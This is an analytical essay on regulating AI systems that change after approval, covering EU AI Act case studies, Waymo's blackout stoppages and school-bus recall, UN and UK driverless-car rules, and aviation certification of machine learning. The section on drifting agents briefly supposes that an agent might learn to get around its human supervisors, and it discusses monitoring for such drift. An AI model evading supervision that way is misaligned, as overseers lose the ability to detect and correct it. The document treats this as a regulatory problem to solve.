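The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and none seem to have appeared by early December. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, explain which systems are high-risk and refer to further guidelines on the duties themselves. Neither set will be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, like those the EU already has for medical device software.

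### What the surrounding duties require of an offline system

The rule on substantial modification is of little use unless somebody notices that a system has changed. Four other articles are meant to make that possible. None requires a permanent connection, but they are harder to satisfy without one.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system controls the pumps at a waterworks in a remote valley and keeps learning from its sensors. Annex III covers the system because it is a safety component in the supply of water. The site's only link to the outside world is a technician's monthly visit.

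Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help identify a substantial modification. The waterworks can do this offline, since a log needs storage but no network. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specifically require a record of the model's weights, but without one an investigator could not tell which version made a particular decision. Six months of daily copies would take up about 3.6 gigabytes for a 20-megabyte model, small enough for a memory card, but almost 10 terabytes for a model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each.

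Human oversight is more difficult. Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's output, override it, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A stop button works without a network if someone is there to press it, but nobody is at the waterworks for most of the month, so a button on the wall would meet Article 14's wording better than its purpose. The provider would have to replace oversight with an embedded constraint, a fallback state that the controller enters by itself, perhaps a fixed pumping schedule.

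Article 15 requires providers to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from, or reduce them as far as possible. Suppose the controller estimates the valley's demand from the water that flows out. If it pumps too little one night, less water flows, so it records lower demand and pumps even less the next night. An engineer might notice the trend after a few days in a connected system, but the offline controller needs protection in its design, such as a separate pressure sensor in the villages or a rule that it stops learning between visits.

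Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance". The Act sets no maximum interval between readings. A provider could therefore plan for monthly data if it could justify the delay, and the justification should depend on how much harm a month of undetected error could do. The Blue Guide supports this approach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guide counts the loss of a device's connection among the safety risks that manufacturers have to consider.

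Correcting a fault is also a problem. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, and someone would have to drive up the valley to do that. The provider could set the controller to return to its original, assessed model after 40 days without contact, which would be safer than switching off the water.

Without such a safeguard, the controller's learning might take it past the assessed limits in the first week after a visit. It could then count as a new, unassessed system under the law for three weeks before anyone found out. The rule that makes a modifier the new provider is written for cases where somebody modifies the system. Here nobody would have decided on the change, so responsibility would presumably stay with the original provider.

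### The recruitment tool

CERRE tests the rule on a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, which the vendor has assessed for that purpose. Later, the retailer's human resources department also uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Unless the vendor anticipated all these changes in the original assessment, they probably amount to a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed and nobody tested the tool on these kinds of data. The retailer would then become a provider, which few human resources departments would expect.

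Schnurr then varies the case, and the answers become much less clear.

In the first variant, the retailer leaves the software unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises, including senior ones. The purpose is still recruitment in the broad sense of Annex III, but the Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes. The vendor described entry-level retail jobs, so using the tool to rank accountants arguably gives it a new purpose. This seems the better reading, because the vendor's tests contain no evidence about accountants.

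The second variant is routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications. The tool may become slightly better or worse for particular demographic groups. If the vendor planned the retraining and set limits on those differences, the change is exempt. If it planned the retraining but set no limits, the exemption is doubtful, because the vendor has not really assessed the changes in performance. Retraining also creates a feedback loop if the new data record which applicants the retailer hired, because the retailer mostly hired people the tool had shortlisted.

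Small changes can also accumulate. If each monthly retraining widened the gap in shortlisting rates between two groups by half a percentage point, no single update would look alarming, but the gap would grow by six points in a year. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office could consider periodically reassessing whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. He presents this as a backstop to be weighed against the burden it would impose, and argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and they would benefit from that position, although the opinions are Schnurr's own. The backstop deserves more weight than he gives it. Article 3(23) refers to "a change" in the singular, so without a cumulative test a provider could substantially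 change a system through small updates that each fall outside the rule.

In the third variant, the retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's controls and adding no new code or data. Since the vendor supplied these controls, it presumably foresaw that customers would use them, but it may not have tested the whole range of settings. If some settings produce discriminatory shortlists, the vendor could restrict the controls to the settings it assessed. This embedded constraint would take little work to add and would also settle the legal question.

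In the fourth variant, the vendor replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. Schnurr reads the definition as covering changes for better or worse, so even an improvement can "affect" compliance. This variant is the most likely of the four to count as a substantial modification because an unknown future model is hard to assess in advance, though the vendor might have planned for the upgrade with a fixed set of tests that any replacement must pass. Vendors often test a new version on some live users first. Schnurr notes that the law might treat such a trial either as research or as deployment of the modified system. If it counts as deployment, the assessment could be required before the trial begins.

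### The hospital chain

CERRE's second case is more troubling because patients may be worse off even though everyone follows the rules. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. Before surgery, System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward after surgery and sounds alarms sooner for those System A classed as high-risk. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on System C's predictions.

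The vendor of System A retrains it on data from a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C were built around System A's old scores, so their performance may fall even though nobody has changed them.

Suppose, for example, that the old version of System A overestimated the risk to elderly patients and put 300 of every 1,000 patients in the high-risk class, while the new version puts 200 there. System C applies looser alarm thresholds to low-risk patients to spare nurses from false alarms, so the other 100 patients now get those thresholds. The vendor of System C tested them on a low-risk group with few elderly people. An alarm that used to sound early for an 85-year-old might now come too late, and System D might give another patient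 an intensive care bed that the 85-year-old is about to need.

Article 3(23) doesn't cover this well. System A changed as planned, and Systems B and C did not change. Only their inputs did, so for them the update amounts to covariate shift. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification may offer a solution. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines treat several linked systems as a single AI system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the same approach applied to modification, the update to System A would be a change to the whole chain. But nobody assessed the chain as a whole, so there is no original assessment to compare it with. The chain also has no obvious provider, unless the hospital became one by connecting the parts.

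Monitoring is a more promising answer. Article 72 requires providers to analyse their system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The vendor of System C can only do this if it knows that System A has changed, and Schnurr finds that the Act largely lacks rules on how firms in a chain should notify one another. The hospital is the only party that can see all four systems. It could use its contracts to require notice of updates, run System C on the new scores for a few weeks without acting on the results, and switch over only if the alarms still come in time.

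The surgeons and nurses who read the scores also depend on the old version. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how users learn over months when to trust a system, and keep relying on that experience after an update has made it obsolete. A planned update that needs no new assessment can still mislead them this way. If every change were announced, users would miss the few that matter, so the paper proposes disclosing only changes above a threshold. In the hospital's case, reclassifying 100 patients in 1,000 should exceed any sensible threshold.

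### Whether two copies are the same system

All these cases require somebody to judge whether a system is still the same one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act relies on such judgements throughout. The conformity assessment describes the system at the start, monitoring checks whether it still fits that description, and a substantial modification marks the point where it has become a different system.

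Ferrario's example is a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers also make changes that the provider does not supervise. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is a different one and some no longer trust it. Ferrario compares three things before and after the changes: what the system is for, the set of requirements that define proper functioning, and how well the system meets them overall. The new fairness constraints changed the set of requirements. He concludes that the original system no longer exists unless the provider had planned for that change.

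Ferrario would measure the third item with a composite score that combines accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities, and reassess the system when the score falls to a lower band. This would prevent small fluctuations from causing constant reassessments. A serious weakness is that the composite could hide a failure to meet one of the Act's requirements, which apply separately. The triage program might become much more accurate for most patients but worse for older patients, and its score could remain in the same band.

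Ferrario's second claim is that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. He imagines a vendor that offers two airports nearly identical face recognition systems and charges far more for the faster one. The authorities regard them as one product because the extra speed matters little when passengers are queuing anyway, but the vendor disagrees. Some older laws have such a test. For example, the EU's rules on medical devices let a manufacturer use clinical data from an equivalent device if it can show that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically similar. Ferrario finds nothing comparable for AI systems that are not part of a regulated product.

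The gap is more serious for copies that learn separately than for a dispute about price. In Ferrario's story, the provider has licensed the triage program to twelve institutions. Suppose each copy retrains itself on local patients, within limits the provider assessed at the start. The learning exemption covers all twelve, so they are legally one system with one conformity assessment. After a year, they may well triage the same patient differently. If the copy in one hospital starts giving people with heart failure too low a priority, should the authorities order the other eleven institutions to stop using theirs?

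By Ferrario's test, the copies are the same system only if they serve the same purpose, have the same requirements, and currently meet them to the same degree. The provider can check the first two conditions from documents, but the third requires fresh measurements at each hospital, and one hospital may see too few relevant cases to provide them. If some copies are offline, the provider cannot begin this comparison until it has collected their data, and by then they may have changed again.

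A sensible authority would vary its answer with the purpose. If one copy fails, it should presume that the others share the fault until somebody has checked them, because they had the same origin and learning method. But it should not accept one copy's good performance as evidence about the others. This would be stricter than Ferrario's test and make separate learning more expensive for providers. That seems fair, since separate learning deprives each hospital of the protection it would otherwise get from the experience of the rest.

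### Agents whose drift nobody can trace

In the boldest claim about the Act and changing systems, Nannini and colleagues argue that providers cannot currently put a high-risk AI agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

They distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour may change in use. An agent that picks tools from a documented list or looks up information is behaving as designed, and this is not a substantial modification if the provider tested and documented it. An agent that updates its weights during use may undergo a substantial modification, unless the provider assessed that learning in advance. The third and hardest case is unintended drift. The agent may find new ways to combine its tools, build up memories that gradually change its behaviour, or learn to get around the people supervising it.

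Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider must show the agent still behaves within the limits of its conformity assessment. A provider that cannot detect when the agent leaves those limits cannot show this, and so fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and monitoring. The paper adds that the underlying EU concept was designed for separate events such as a firmware update. Under the Blue Guide, whether a modified product counts as new depends partly on whether somebody has made it available, which never happens when an agent drifts for months in the same office.

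The claim is wrong about timing. The paper, dated April 2026, describes the requirements as "already binding" and its conclusion as the current legal position. The high-risk rules were then due to apply in August 2026, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. Until 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not stop a company from selling a recruitment agent with untraceable drift, although data protection and discrimination law already apply to such an agent.

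The claim is largely convincing as an interpretation of the rules that will apply from then. Article 72 requires data that let the provider evaluate continuous compliance, and a provider that cannot detect drift does not have such data. The best reply is that a provider might not need to trace the drift if it could limit the consequences. For example, a waterworks agent that can only choose pump speeds within a safe range stays within that range however it drifts. But such limits do not help much with a recruitment agent, because discrimination lies in the pattern of many decisions, each of which may look acceptable.

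Enforcement will probably be weaker than the argument suggests. Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own systems, and a provider that cannot detect drift in its agent may sincerely believe that it complies. Nannini and colleagues also concede that mature methods for evaluating agents' behaviour do not yet exist, so even a conscientious firm could not buy them.

They propose treating the agent's changing state as a series of versions. The provider would save the agent's list of tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it automatically when the difference exceeds a threshold. This is feasible for an agent in a data centre. An offline agent could save the same snapshots but, like an offline medical device, would have to test itself. A provider could avoid much of the difficulty by clearing the agent's memory after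 each session and fixing its list of tools, but the agent would then never improve with experience.

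## Driverless cars: remote correction and lost connections

A robotaxi company can usually reach every car it runs by radio, so it can change the whole fleet's behaviour without bringing any cars into a garage. These are favourable conditions for oversight and correction, but two episodes at Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, show where they still fall short. In December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco because they needed more help than its staff could give. During the same school year, its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and they continued to do so after Waymo sent out a software update to prevent it.

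### How a fleet changes and what its remote staff do

Robotaxis generally do not learn individually. The company gathers data from all its cars, retrains its models centrally, tests a new release and sends it to the fleet. Between releases, the model in each car does not change. Because the cars run much the same software, a fault in one suggests that the others may have it too. This advantage no longer held for the self-adjusting insulin pumps in the earlier example.

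Some of the training data comes from people who help the cars remotely. Motional, another robotaxi developer, said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a driving path that a remote worker has reviewed can become training data for every car. About 90% of Motional's remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by March 2026. The cars have probably become better at getting round obstacles, but Motional gave no totals, so the share may also have fallen because other kinds of request grew.

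Remote staff seldom drive the cars themselves. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car in a confusing situation sends a question to a person, who answers or suggests a path. The car's software then decides whether to follow the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those abroad. About 70 people are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

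One person can serve 43 cars only if few of them need help at once. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo replied that the number of requests would reveal little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to publishing a raw count of requests, but it does not apply to the number of times a car stands still until somebody answers, which a city would have good reason to want.

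A car that loses its connection has to enter a fallback state. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and stop. Nuro programs its cars to do something similar. The fallback is an embedded constraint, like the run-time monitors in aircraft. But the senator's report points out that this fallback assumes the car can get off the road without advice. The car may also need a person before it can set off again.

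### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

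Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

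Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the backlog could build up so quickly. Suppose that on a normal evening each of the 829 cars requests help once an hour, and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. Seven people could handle the requests. If a blackout makes each car request help every five minutes, the work would take 83 people, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day, together with forecasts of trips and mileage.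 This works when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but not when a blackout makes them all need help at once.

The city describes a considerably worse disruption than Waymo does. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews.

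Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. The city concedes that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's. Even so, the ambulance delay alone shows that a stationary car can be unsafe.

Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car on a quiet street, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars stop in the same district. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult when remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

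A lost connection could have the same effect as a staff shortage, since the car gets no answer either way. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether the network failures contributed to the stoppages. In an earthquake, mobile networks might well fail first.

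Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in questions about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions they send. Both changes should help in a similar power cut, but the second presumably depends on a message reaching the cars. A car that could infer a blackout from several dark signals in a row, and leave the traffic lane if nobody answered within a minute, would be less vulnerable. But it would also make more decisions without the human check that Waymo originally thought necessary.

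In March 2026 Waymo apologised to the city's supervisors for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both sides agreed that the present system relies too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Both would be worth having even if Waymo's changes work, because the next emergency may disrupt the cars in some other way.

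### The school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping or slowing down for a bus, while children might still be crossing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. A routine software update had therefore spread the fault through the fleet, and Waymo later used another update to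 correct it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and it reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The whole process took eight weeks, including less than two weeks for the rollout.

Waymo decided on the formal recall afterwards, on 2 December, and filed the report for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It owned all the vehicles and had already updated them, so there were no other owners to notify and no repairs to schedule. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

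It is less clear how well the correction worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed it had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, disagreed. In a letter that November, it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, because the rollout continued until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

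This cannot explain later violations. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. The rate had probably fallen, but there had still been five more violations in roughly eight weeks, a period that included the winter holidays.

One of the January cases had a different cause, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January an empty Waymo stopped for a bus on the other side of the road and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which slightly supports Waymo's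 comparison.

The November update corrected a fault in the car's reasoning about priority vehicles, so it did not address wrong answers from remote workers. The companies told Senator Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but he cites this case in his report as a reason to doubt that. A car can most easily reject advice that conflicts with what it detects, such as a path through a cyclist. In this case the car had requested help because it could not reliably identify what it was detecting, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. It would be safer for the car to stay put whenever it detects a possible stop arm, whatever the remote worker says, though it would sometimes wait needlessly.

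In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's update was an adequate remedy. Most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That does not by itself show that the update failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the agency presumably counted later incidents over a longer period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. Waymo took 13 days to update its fleet, but almost a year passed before the regulator formally asked whether the update was adequate.

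Other recalls suggest that Waymo's corrections may sometimes be too narrow. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A closed lane is similar to a closed ramp. An engineer can correct the behaviour that caused the last incident within weeks, but finding every situation that might produce a similar one takes much longer.

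### What American regulators learn and who can stop a fleet

Manufacturers certify their own cars and can sell them without NHTSA's prior approval. The agency intervenes when it finds a defect. A recall report like Waymo's describes a fault and its remedy in detail, but the agency receives it only after the company has investigated and decided that a recall is necessary.

A standing federal order also requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. As amended in 2025, it gives them only five days to report the most serious ones. The order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone or one that blocks an ambulance, because neither is a crash. In Austin, much of the evidence came from the school district's own cameras, and a town without them might have had no independent count.

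NHTSA responded mildly to that evidence. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an agency official asked Waymo whether it had stopped, or planned to stop, operating while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested, but did not order it to do so. The district was still making the same request in January, according to Education Week (2026). NHTSA can order a recall, but only through a formal process that would probably take longer than Waymo needs to write new software.

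States can act faster because they issue the permits. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, days before the company filed that month's recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo was still developing a remedy when it filed the recall for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, so the ban addressed the problem before an update could. The ban also let the cars keep working on ordinary streets. A regulator can act early more easily when it can restrict part of a service instead of shutting it all down.

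California also collects data that the federal crash order does not cover. Companies must give the Public Utilities Commission quarterly reports of stops like those in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo treats the reports as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January 2026 hearing at which the company initially declined to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo published the total three weeks later, but San Francisco still cannot see where each car stopped or for how long, details it would need to keep routes open for ambulances. At least this part of the secrecy seems hard to justify, because the commission that receives the information does not run the ambulances.

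### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets shared technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It is not yet in force. United Nations (2026), a formal notice to member countries, describes it as draft Regulation No. 185 and allows six months for objections. The UN received the text on 28 July, so the objection period cannot end before late January 2027.

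The regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The forum adopted a parallel text, called a Global Technical Regulation, that can also serve countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel text requires a safety management system, a mixture of simulated, track and road tests, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system can drive safely.

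A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and responding to incidents. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, it has to cover the driving system's entire life. Reviewing these procedures suits software that changes every few weeks better than a fixed set of driving tests, because a regulator that has examined how a company tests its releases has some reason to trust the next one. US change control plans for medical devices are stricter in one respect, since each change has its own pass mark.

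Under the UN approach, the regulator learns mostly what the manufacturer finds and reports. The school bus case gives some reason to trust this approach, since Waymo's monitoring detected the first known violation three days before the first citation. But it also shows the approach's limits, because Waymo thought the problem was solved while the district's cameras were still recording violations. Regulators would benefit from also collecting reports from schools, fire services and bus drivers and comparing them with the manufacturer's.

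The rules also require a data recorder, which stores information about what the automated system was doing. It is especially useful when a car has lost its connection, because the evidence stays on board until somebody can retrieve it. The recorder helps explain an incident afterwards but does not shorten it.

In May 2026 a proposed amendment, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a phrase about falling back to a "mitigated risk condition". The new wording fits the San Francisco evidence better, because a car that stops in front of a fire engine reduces one risk but creates another.

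A national authority can withdraw a type approval it has granted, but type approval mainly governs which vehicles a company may sell. The power to take cars already in service off the road comes largely from national law.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has written that power into the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Before a vehicle may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. That responsibility continues while the car is in use, so it covers a bad update in the third year as well as a fault on the first day. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while its automated features are engaged, as explained in CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

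The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and it has a separate procedure for urgent suspensions. If officials learned that cars were passing school buses, they would not need to wait for the company to declare a recall. They could also respond more narrowly by varying the authorisation, perhaps to ban the cars near schools at certain hours, which Austin asked for but could not impose.

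The Act also lets the government require information from the companies and issue redress notices when a company breaks the rules and road users suffer as a result. CMS notes that the harm can be as slight as "inconvenience" or "annoyance". If a stalled robotaxi held up a bus for 41 minutes, as happened in San Francisco, the passengers might therefore get some remedy even though nobody was hurt. Insurers compensate people who are injured, and product liability law determines who ultimately pays for defective software.

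It is not known how quickly these powers would work in practice. As of summer 2026, much of the system still depended on detailed regulations that the government had not yet made, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services have been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. A suspension also needs a practical way to get the cars off the road. If officials ordered a fleet to stop immediately and the cars halted wherever they were, the order could cause a repeat of the San Francisco blockage.

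The Act's first schedule contains a backstop procedure for varying, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation when the responsible entity is defunct. A robotaxi fleet depends on its company for updates and remote staff, and could lose both at once if the company failed. The government could then withdraw the authorisation, but it would still need someone to collect the cars.

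## Aircraft: frozen models and run-time monitors

An aircraft in flight has no fallback as simple as a robotaxi's stop at the roadside, and a software correction that arrives after landing may come too late. Aviation regulators therefore concentrate on preventing change, and so far they have mostly considered machine-learned software that its maker freezes before flight. Engineers who want to use less predictable software can pair it with a run-time monitor, a simple, verified component that overrides the software when it reaches a set limit.

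### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space and back. A control movement that barely turns an aircraft in thin air can turn it violently in thick air, so engineers gave one X-15 a flight control system that adjusted its own gain, meaning how strongly the controls responded, as conditions changed. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA analysis, no other X-15 had such a system.

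On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft. According to NASA, it dropped from its carrier plane at 45,000 feet (about 14 km), and somewhere above 85,000 feet an electrical disturbance distracted Adams and slightly degraded his control. The aircraft climbed to 266,000 feet (81 km) while its heading slowly drifted, and the drift became a spin. Adams recovered from the spin but came out upside down, diving at 4.7 times the speed of sound. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* reports that as the air thickened, the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate. The system should have lowered its gain at this point, but the oscillation prevented it. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

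The adaptive controller contributed to the crash only after the electrical fault and the spin. A NASA report quoted in Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* nevertheless blamed the crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that worked well only while the aircraft resembled the one its designers had assumed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One fatal accident in almost half a century does not show that such systems are especially dangerous, but few crewed aircraft have used them.

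The more useful lesson is about the limits of testing. Flight 3-65 was the 65th free flight of the third X-15, so the aircraft had come back safely 64 times. Even if all those flights had been alike, 64 successes would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with losing the aircraft on almost 5% of flights. The system adjusted its settings by a fixed method, much as the iLet insulin pump does, rather than learning in the modern sense. This is the kind of adaptation that a maker can test most thoroughly before sale, yet the tests had not included an inverted dive at Mach 4.7.

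### Learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly postponed dealing with AI that keeps learning in operation. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer of learned AI may collect flight data, retrain the model and install the new version, but each version needs its own safety assurance, meaning enough evidence that its risks are acceptable. Nobody can check every version of a learning AI, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA thinks this may need new regulations, perhaps with active performance monitoring or repeated certification. It gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain early-stage research for more than three years, until at least the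 second half of 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has reached a similar position through a different process. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA writes general guidance first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. EASA's concept papers of 2021 and 2024 concentrate on "offline supervised learning", in which a model trains on labelled examples before it flies and then stops learning. "Offline" here refers to when the training happens, but the FAA avoids the word because readers might think it refers to an internet connection. EASA also said that it would at first reject applications with machine-learned parts in the top two of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

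Few firm rules have followed. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. The website 120magl reports that the draft excludes systems that go on learning in operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. This summary is second-hand but fits EASA's earlier position. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

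In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of a third concept paper, which extends to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be remote or absent. A model can learn this way in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights, so reinforcement learning need not mean learning in flight.

The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is also late. Bezzecchi and his co-authors expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European group helping to write it, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, where failures have less serious effects.

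Meanwhile, regulators approve systems project by project. The clearest example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. The FAA and Collins agreed in writing on what evidence would show that the network meets existing regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard this as proof that new algorithms can be approved under current processes. But this was about the easiest case to approve, because the pilot makes the decision, the function is at level D, and engineers can presumably check the network's answers against those of the algorithm it replaces.

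### Why certification needs a fixed model

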